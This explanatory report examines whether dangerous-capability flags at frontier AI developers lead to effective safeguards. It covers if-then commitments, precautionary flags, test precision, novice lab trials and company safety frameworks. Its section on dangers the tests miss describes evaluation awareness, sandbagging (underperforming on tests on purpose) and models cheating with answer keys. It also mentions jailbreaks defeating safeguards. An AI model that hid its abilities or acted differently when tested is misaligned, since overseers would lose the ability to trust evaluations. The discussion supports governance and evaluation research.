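# Whether pre-deployment dangerous-capability flags lead to effective mitigation

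## What a dangerous-capability flag is and what should follow it

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models run dangerous-capability evaluations before release. These test whether a model could carry out, or seriously help someone carry out, severe harm such as a biological attack or a major cyberattack. The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability that it has defined in advance and at which stronger safeguards should apply. A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure that makes the capability harder to misuse or steal. A flag is a finding, by the developer or an outside evaluator, that a model has crossed a threshold or that nobody can rule this out.

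Developers publish policies, called frontier safety frameworks, that link thresholds to safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. The dangers these policies cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research, in which a model does the work of an expert AI researcher and so speeds up the building of further models. Many frameworks group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Some also cover models that copy themselves from server to server or manipulate people on a large scale.

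The risks from weapons and cyberattacks mostly involve a person with bad intentions, and a safeguard can restrict that person's use of the model. A filter on the public product doesn't address the risks from automated research, because the user is likely to be the developer itself.

A threshold also does not settle what happens once a model crosses it. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how companies change their frameworks over time, separately codes sentences that define what result counts as crossing a threshold and sentences that specify what the company must then do, which the study calls "consequence linkage". A company can be exact about one and vague about the other. All twelve policies in METR's count describe safeguards for deployed models, but only nine define capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a release.

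### If-then commitments

In 2023, METR introduced the idea of deciding in advance how to respond to a test result, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind that September. Karnofsky (2024) explained the idea for readers outside the field in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Karnofsky had worked on the idea with METR and credits the name "if-then commitments" to another paper. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure through his spouse to both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI.

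Under an if-then commitment, a developer must have mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them there. Karnofsky's example is a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Someone with the right training can produce certain chemical or biological weapons on a fairly modest budget, but few people have that training, and very few of them would want to make such weapons. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove the training barrier for anyone with access to it.

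Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers the response a "tripwire." He proposes defining it as the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give the actor a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He assumes the actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the subject.

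If a model has this capability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined actor would reliably fail to get the advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even store such a model until it can. Karnofsky thinks this probably means pausing further development at the first warning signs.

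Part of the appeal is political. People who expect such models soon can sign the same commitment as people who think they will never arrive, since for the second group it amounts to little more than running tests. The commitment also helps a company schedule its work. If the company expects the capability in two years, it knows the safeguards have to be ready by then.

The difficulties are mostly with the "if". Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely. Most tests are also far easier than the real task, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score doesn't show that the model could do the real task. He therefore suggests a buffer, so that developers act when tests put a model near the tripwire rather than waiting for proof. A later paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposes adding "limit evals", the hardest tests that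 anyone could in principle run. In one, the model would guide an amateur through every step of a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Such a test would be slow and expensive. As for the "then", Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he argues that regulation will have to take over.

Developers reached the "if" in 2025. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that over 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe flags at three companies, all concerning biological or chemical weapons:

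| Developer | Model | What the developer found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5-Thinking | Treated as "High" capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out that further testing would show the threshold crossed |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Set off an early-warning alert |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's findings were precautionary flags. Each company acted without proof that its model had crossed the line, because it could not rule out the danger. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* repeats remarks from TIME in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested that a user of Claude Opus 4 might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

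All three companies released their models with extra safeguards, so the commitments led them to act. It is harder to say whether the safeguards were enough. Bengio and colleagues call the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain, partly because outsiders have little information for checking compliance.

### Why developers test a model with and without its safeguards

Most publicly available models are trained to decline harmful requests. If such a model declines to help a tester with a pathogen, the tester learns something about the training but very little about whether the model could have helped. Developers therefore also test a pre-mitigation (or "helpful-only") model, a version without safeguards that answers every request. Its score estimates the worst case, in which a user has defeated the safeguards or a thief has stolen the weights and removed the safeguards.

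*FUSE* (2026), a proposed method for testing language models, puts the problem in a formula. Let RR be the share of harmful questions on which the model gives no usable answer, and H the average severity of the answers it does give, in points on a scoring scale. The expected harm score per question is then

(1 − RR) × H.

One hypothetical model declines 99 percent of harmful questions, but the answers it does give score 10 points for severity. Another declines none, but its answers score only 0.1 because it knows almost nothing useful. Both models have a combined score of 0.1, but someone who bypassed the refusals would get answers with much higher severity scores from the first. *FUSE* therefore reports the refusal rate and severity side by side, and warns that the combined score is not a probability of real-world harm.

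If a model shows little dangerous capability when tested without safeguards, that result, taken at face value, is a reason to release it with no special protection. If it shows high capability, the developer has reason to build safeguards and then needs to test whether they work. This test, called a safeguard evaluation, uses the post-mitigation model, which is the version users will get, with its safeguards in place. It measures how much effort it takes to get harmful help from the model. The main concern at this stage is residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards on.

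Companies take this last step in different ways. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some frameworks list the safeguards that a given capability requires, while others require another assessment of overall risk after the safeguards are in place. A list is easier to check, but a developer can install every safeguard on it and still have a model that fails under attack. The additional assessment is useful only if the standard for passing it is adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looked at one developer that promises "maximal capability evaluations" followed by a "safeguards evaluation", and found no explanation of how the developer runs the second evaluation or what result would be good enough.

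### The possible responses

A developer with a flagged model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or answers and block those that appear dangerous. The developer can also tighten security to protect the model's weights from theft.

A developer can limit who may use the model. Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public in September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic had done much the same in April with Claude Mythos Preview, which The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes as open only to partner organisations for defensive security work.

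A developer can delay or withhold a model's release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough, as reported in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A developer can also pause its own internal work on a model, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists among the measures the company has taken.

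Some of the best-known pauses in training or release had causes other than a dangerous-capability flag, so counting every delay as the result of one would overstate what flags do. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model fell short on staying within the scope of its instructions and on reporting its work to the user, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A model can fail in these ways without crossing any weapons or cyber threshold. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said that no specific incident or concern lay behind the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

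### One model from test to harm avoided

Suppose a company has trained a model, M, and wants to release it. The case and its numbers are invented.

The company recruits 100 people with no laboratory background and sets them a harmless exercise that resembles the hard parts of producing a pathogen. Fifty have only the internet, and three of them succeed. The other 50 also have the pre-mitigation version of M, and 14 succeed. The exercise is shorter and easier than the real thing, so the result does not prove that M could take a novice to a working weapon. But the company can no longer rule it out, so the evaluators raise a precautionary flag. If they had given the volunteers a version of M that worked poorly, or too little time, they might have seen no difference and raised no flag.

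The flag goes to the executives, who must decide how to respond. A rival is about to launch, and the executives could doubt the trial because the sample was small and the exercise was artificial. In this story, they accept the finding and postpone their own launch.

Engineers then train M to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens, place a classifier on both requests and answers, and move the weights to more secure storage. The company hires a red team to act as attackers. Within three days the team finds a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets M to answer nearly every harmful question in the area. The engineers fix the weakness, and a new team tries for four weeks without finding another. If the company did not set a standard beforehand, it will be deciding whether four weeks is enough with a launch date in mind.

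The company releases M, and millions of people use it. The classifier sometimes blocks legitimate questions from biologists, which is a drawback of the safeguard. One user wants to make a weapon and asks M for help. The classifier blocks his requests, and after several attempts he gives up on M.

The block prevented harm only if the man would have succeeded with M's help and does not succeed without it. The company does not control these facts and may never learn them. If he would have failed anyway, because he could not get the materials or lacked the patience, the block changed nothing. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree on how far such practical barriers still hold novices back. The block also changed nothing if he switches to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, with the same ability and no working safeguards.

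### Detection yield and downstream benefit

Detection yield is how many of the dangerous models the tests flag. It differs from downstream benefit, which is the harm prevented by flagging a model and mitigating the danger, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose a developer builds five models, two of them are dangerous, and the tests flag exactly those two. The yield is perfect, but the benefit is nil if executives overrule both findings. It is also nil if they act on the findings but a jailbreak that circulates online within a week defeats the safeguards, or if the safeguards hold but every would-be attacker has access to an equally good model elsewhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related point about evaluation in general: a capability can escape detection, people can misunderstand a result, or other priorities can override an accurate result. Better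 tests help directly with the first of these failures, perhaps somewhat with the second, and hardly at all with the third.

A flag should not be credited with effects that would have happened without it. If a company would have put the same classifier on every new model anyway, the classifier may prevent harm, but the flag added nothing. Flagging a harmless model can cause delay and block questions without improving safety.

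Both the yield and the benefit are hard to observe. Knowing the yield exactly would require knowing which models are truly dangerous, and as Karnofsky points out, the experiment that would settle this involves novices producing and releasing actual weapons. The benefit is even harder to observe because it consists of events that did not happen, so any estimate of it depends on assumptions about how many people would have tried and how many would have succeeded.

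In an early case of a withheld model, OpenAI declined in February 2019 to release the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. It published the model that November, and by then the feared harms had not appeared. One could credit the delay, but The Decoder suggests that this was partly because alternatives were already available. It quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who doubted at the time that the staged release had been very useful, since others could easily replicate the work.

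## How a test result becomes a flag and how the flag can be wrong

A flag depends on people's judgment as well as on a test score. Testers decide which tests to run and how hard to try to elicit the model's capabilities, and then someone judges how close to the threshold a result must be to raise a flag. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their procedures for this.

### From score to verdict

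Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. A novice here means anyone with a basic technical background in the subject.

Testing starts with elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability. To get as much out of the model as a capable attacker could, OpenAI tests a pre-mitigation version on its most powerful settings with the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages). If OpenAI planned to release the weights, its testers might also train the model further on the dangerous task, since an attacker could do the same.

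OpenAI then runs automated tests. It sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, which is a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The biology tests cover five stages of making and using a weapon, from first idea to release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. These tests are quick enough to run on every new model, but they measure danger only indirectly.

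If the company needs more evidence, it can order what it calls a deep dive. Experts may probe the model by hand, outside organisations may test it, or researchers may run a laboratory study with human participants. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar progression across the industry. A developer can first compare the new model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model is stronger, testers check whether it removes a specific bottleneck that experts believe holds attackers back, such as a lack of laboratory skills. If no bottleneck clearly remains, they can simulate a large part of an attack with volunteers, much as the developer of the invented model M did.

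OpenAI's staff put the automated results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. The group also considers how good the tests were, so a score above the indicative threshold does not decide its finding. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. This procedure may soon change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

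Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on argument than on preset scores. Company experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

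The Frontier Model Forum suggests separating the teams that test models from the teams that build them, to make the testing more objective. The final decision is still subject to commercial pressure, because in both companies the people who make that decision also run the business.

### Below, above or not ruled out

If a model does badly on every relevant test even after serious elicitation, the developer can place it below the threshold. To place it above, the developer needs positive evidence, such as a trial in which volunteers with the model did far better than volunteers without it. Many recent models do too well on the automated tests to be placed below the threshold, but nobody has run a test close enough to a real attack to show whether they are above it. Developers then say they cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

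Whether a test result becomes a flag depends partly on where a policy places the burden of proof. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its ordinary safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that might be close to a threshold did not meet this condition, even if it had not crossed one. Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as a precaution for this reason.

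OpenAI's framework commits the company to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a capability threshold, but it does not list "cannot rule out" among the findings its Safety Advisory Group can make. OpenAI took a precautionary approach with ChatGPT agent in 2025. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company used the "cannot rule out" wording in August 2026 for the hacking abilities of its Astra model.

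AI News reports that Anthropic encountered a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model is near a threshold and the evidence does not show which side it is on. The company had hoped that thresholds would give the industry clear points at which to act.

Uncertainty of this kind does not always lead to a flag. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage human work. Its policy would have required something close to this if the model had crossed the threshold, so counting only official flags would miss this case.

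### How often a flag is right

Suppose, for illustration, that developers build 100 models and 10 of them are dangerous. Suppose also that the tests catch 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 20 percent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not dangerous | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Only 8 of the 26 flags are right, or about 31 percent. Statisticians call this share the precision of the tests, and they call the 80 percent the recall. If b is the share of models that are dangerous, r the recall and f the rate of false alarms among harmless models, then

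precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

Precision is low here because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by nine to one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false flags. If 50 of the 100 models were dangerous, the same tests would produce 40 true flags and 10 false ones, and 80 percent of flags would be right. Flags could therefore become more trustworthy as a larger share of models becomes dangerous, even if the tests stay the same.

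OpenAI wants tests with both high precision and high recall. Better tests can raise both, but a developer that simply becomes more cautious usually raises recall and lowers precision. Suppose it now flags every model it cannot clear. It catches all 10 dangerous models but also flags 40 percent of the 90 harmless ones. That makes 36 false flags, so only 22 percent of its flags are right.

The 31 percent does not measure how much harm the flags prevent. The two missed models could be the most dangerous of the ten. Let C be the cost of responding to one flag and B the harm that a response prevents when the model really is dangerous. Responding to all 26 flags costs 26C and prevents 8B, so it is worthwhile only if B exceeds 3.25C. B could easily be that large if a response would stop a mass-casualty attack, even though most of the flags are wrong.

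In reality nobody knows b, r or f. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a developer tends to use similar tests on successive models. If those tests are bad at detecting a particular danger, the developer may miss it every time.

### Dangers the tests miss

A model that fails a dangerous task might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore argues that tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but can't rule out that it has more. Its main example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5 percent of the memory flaws in a cybersecurity test. When another team gave it better scaffolding, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

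Google DeepMind's testers saw a smaller effect, with a few weeks of deliberate elicitation raising scores by roughly another 30 percent (Phuong 2024, *Dangerous Capability Evals*). Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, although it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. These examples are two years old, and Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might need less help to show what they can do.

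Developers try to allow for weak elicitation. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do and says it reassesses its evaluations as techniques improve. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that a test can rule out misuse only if the testers are better than the attackers at finding what the model can do. That is realistic against amateurs but much harder against a state with its own specialists, particularly one that has stolen the weights.

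Testers can also miss an ability because they never thought to look for it. They base their tests on threats people have already imagined, but a model trained on genetic data, for example, might find a biological threat no expert has considered. OpenAI's main categories of danger have to be plausible and measurable, among other criteria. This makes sense for a testing programme, but a danger nobody can yet measure will have no threshold.

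Some developers test for simpler abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one, as an early warning. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this is reliable, since both abilities could appear at the same time.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then behaves differently from how it would in ordinary use, the test result is misleading. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The best model scored 0.83 overall, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

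*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

These scores depend partly on method. Li and colleagues found that the wording of the questions affected the scores, and that questions chosen for one model could understate another's ability by up to 0.08. They also found that every model they asked judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use. So the 2025 and 2026 figures do not form a clean trend, although the pattern within each family suggests that newer models are better at this.

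A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked, while working, that it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during its training. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found, from their internal activity alone, that all six distinguished test prompts from real ones.

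The same paper cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. This evaluation awareness is a problem for alignment tests because a model can behave well when it knows it is being tested. A capability test is harder to distort, because the model would have to recognise the test and then underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

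OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging as a risk to be studied. If a model sandbags, the framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes it or a deliberately high estimate of the model's ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise that tested whether auditors could catch sandbagging. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to do badly on certain tests. It gave the others odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the auditors. A second team then had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests. The paper notes that someone with bad intentions could also train a model to underperform in this way.

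Evaluation awareness can also produce false alarms. Li and colleagues mention models that use their knowledge of being in a test to cheat. A model that finds the answer key gets a high score without the ability the test is meant to measure.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Precautionary flags in biology rest largely on written tests and expert judgement. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether AI helps beginners in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet without AI tools or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

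Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers attended up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked on harmless tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core steps were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that carried a fluorescent marker. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

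Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. More of its members succeeded at growing cells, 68.8 percent against 55.3 percent, though this could also be chance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 percent of novices would succeed without AI, the central estimate implies that about 14 percent would succeed with it, with a range of about 7 to 26 percent.

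According to the volunteers' records, AI gave usable instructions for growing cells but often proposed wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, which may explain why its help was limited. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The volunteers could use Claude Opus 4 throughout the trial and GPT-5 for about the last two weeks, and developers had flagged both models in 2025. The trial would count heavily against those flags if they had meant that an ordinary novice with one of these models would suddenly become competent in the laboratory. The result fits better with the view that models of that period gave most beginners a small advantage or none, in which case the flags may well have been false alarms.

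The developers, however, had said only that they could not rule out serious help, and the trial does not rule it out either. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core sequence. Far fewer did, so there were few completions to compare. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

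The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The volunteers did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one process. But they had at most 156 hours, while the attacker in Karnofsky's proposed threshold has six months. An attacker might also be more skilled with AI than these volunteers, 40 percent of whom never showed a model a photograph of their work.

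The result does not show that the models of 2026 are harmless. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers have since released models that are stronger in general and better at using tools. Hong and colleagues also note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors in sequence analysis, which was one of the main weaknesses in the trial. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. For a 2026 model, the trial is mainly a reason to doubt that a high score on a written test means the model would make a novice capable. A developer that wanted to show a new model was harmless would need to run a new trial.

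### The case for and against precautionary flags

The main argument for precautionary flags is that missing a danger can do far more harm than raising a false alarm. A false alarm inconveniences users and delays products, and the company can reverse it when better evidence arrives. A missed danger could contribute to a mass-casualty attack, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has released them. Good evidence also takes time. The novice trial ran for eight weeks, and the paper appeared about six months after the last session. A developer that waited for such a result before adding safeguards would have had its model on the market without them in the meantime.

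Tests can only set a lower bound on what a model can do, which is another reason for the buffer that Karnofsky proposed. Taken too far, this argument justifies flagging every model, because no test can prove that an ability is absent. The developer still has to decide where to stop, and outsiders have little basis for challenging its decision. By December 2025, OpenAI was assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk, according to a short Bloomberg notice (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). That may be prudent, but flagging every new model doesn't help anyone tell which ones are more dangerous. It could also give the developer less reason to run expensive trials, since it has already accepted the safeguards that a bad result would require.

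Classifiers also block some questions from legitimate users. Anthropic plans to exempt trusted users from some of these filters, which would help students and small laboratories without the right contacts less than researchers who can get approval. Its policy includes no estimate of how much legitimate work the filters prevent.

In cybersecurity, a false flag could also reduce safety. A model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and the people who repair the software, and OpenAI argues that defenders should have such models so they can fix flaws first. A false flag that keeps the model from defenders leaves those flaws open for longer.

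The strength of the case for a precautionary flag therefore depends on what the flag triggers. A narrow filter on weapons-related questions barely affects most users, so it can be worth adding even if the model is probably harmless. Withholding a whole model is far more disruptive and needs either stronger evidence of danger or a much larger potential harm. OpenAI's framework partly reflects this, since under it the Safety Advisory Group is meant to keep its recommendations as targeted as possible. A precautionary flag is also easier to defend if the developer says what evidence would lift it. Otherwise the restriction can stay in place after the uncertainty is resolved, without anyone outside the company knowing.

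## What company rules and laws require after a flag

A company's frontier safety framework sets out what the company must do after flagging a model. Some of these duties apply during development, while others begin only when the company wants to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that the company was still applying its April 2025 Preparedness Framework in September 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026. The rows below for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which makes Grok, describe frameworks published in 2025.

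| Developer and edition | What it must do after a crossing | Who decides | When the duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Critical: halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | High: mostly at release, with security controls earlier. Critical: during development |
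| Anthropic, July 2026 | Explain in a Risk Report how dangerous its models are, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Reports also cover some unreleased models |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate, and tighten security | Internal governance bodies | Before general release, and for some capabilities before large-scale internal use |
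| Meta, February 2025 | High: withhold the model until safeguards lower the risk. Critical: stop development | Senior leaders | High: at release. Critical: during development |
| xAI, August 2025 | Keep the safeguarded model within set limits, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Staff assigned as "risk owners" manage each risk | Before release |

xAI's limit is the easiest to check because it is a number. But a model can pass such a test and still give way to an attacker who tries harder than the testers did. The other four companies rely on someone's judgment that the safeguards are good enough.

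### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI calls a model High if it significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new way of causing such harm. The company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

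OpenAI's requirements for a model at the High capability level depend on the type of danger. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI must secure the model and have safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. For cybersecurity, it must also protect against the model itself acting harmfully, and this duty applies to large-scale use inside the company. For AI research, the framework requires only security controls, even though a model at that level would help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineering assistant.

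Before releasing a High model, OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could lead to severe harm, match each to a safeguard, and record how well that safeguard works and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest changes.

At the Critical level, the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is the framework's strictest requirement, but the framework does not define that standard.

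### How much safety is enough

Under its framework, OpenAI can release a High model only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework does not specify an acceptable probability of harm or how long the safeguards should withstand an expert attacker. Staff choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, so two teams could apply the rule to the same model and reach different conclusions. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 edition clearer than its predecessor but argues that, without a stated level of assurance, it "isn't much of a commitment."

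Leaving the standard open can be justified. OpenAI used to repeat the capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now calls flawed. A low score may reflect only refusals that a persistent attacker could get past. Judging each safeguard separately is a better way to find weaknesses. Any fixed numerical standard would also depend on estimates of attackers' skill and persistence that nobody can make with much confidence.

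OpenAI could keep its method flexible and still publish the pass marks it chose before testing. Outsiders would then be able to see whether the company had lowered them when a model did badly. Under its framework, OpenAI promises to release information about the safeguards on any model beyond the High threshold, but it may summarise or redact that information.

OpenAI's leaders can also reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, whose members they appoint for one-year terms. They can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, can accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review the leaders' decision, and the board can reverse it. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations.

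This arrangement makes clear who is responsible, and it avoids giving a veto to an advisory group that could be too cautious or wrong. But it does nothing to offset the commercial pressure on the people in charge. The group also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. The company disputes this and says the team remains.

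### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not put in place the protections its framework requires against a model acting harmfully on its own. OpenAI denied any breach. It argued that the framework required these protections only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

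The framework's wording partly supports both sides, but on a plain reading it favours the complaint. Its list of duties for a High cybersecurity model includes these protections for large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. That condition comes from the framework's description of the risk, which is that a model with both abilities could get around OpenAI's own monitoring.

An appendix to OpenAI's framework gives the company a better defence. It lists several ways to show that a model will not cause harm by itself, and one is to show that the model cannot carry out such tasks autonomously. On this reading, the duty did apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI could meet it with good evidence that the model lacked autonomy. The dispute is then about how good that evidence was, since seeing no signs of autonomy is weaker evidence than a negative result from a test that could have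 detected it.

### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

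The clause makes the most sense when the rival's model is just as capable and just as easy to obtain, as when a company such as DeepSeek publishes its model's weights.

But two models are rarely equal in every respect. An attacker who has to find, install and run an unfamiliar model may give up. Two companies that both use the clause could also lower their standards step by step, each judging its own step harmless. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival limits this only a little, because the rival may have almost none.

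OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release can therefore influence its judgment without OpenAI announcing that it has relaxed a requirement.

### Rules that change as models improve

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. A little over a year later, on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its Astra model. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let other work continue.

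On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the framework. In a September 1 post, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). At the end of the month, the company was still working on new rules. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, calls for structured safety documents before any major training run continues and describes full safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new edition of the framework among its posts from October 7 to November 9.

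OpenAI appears to have reached Critical before making the update it had said it "expected" to make, though it had not promised one. It did publish descriptions of the protections it now required, and the flag did change how it handled the model. But OpenAI worked out what a Critical model needed only after it had one, and 25 days passed between the first warning and a finding that the safeguards were good enough. A standard written earlier would have been harder to tailor to the model.

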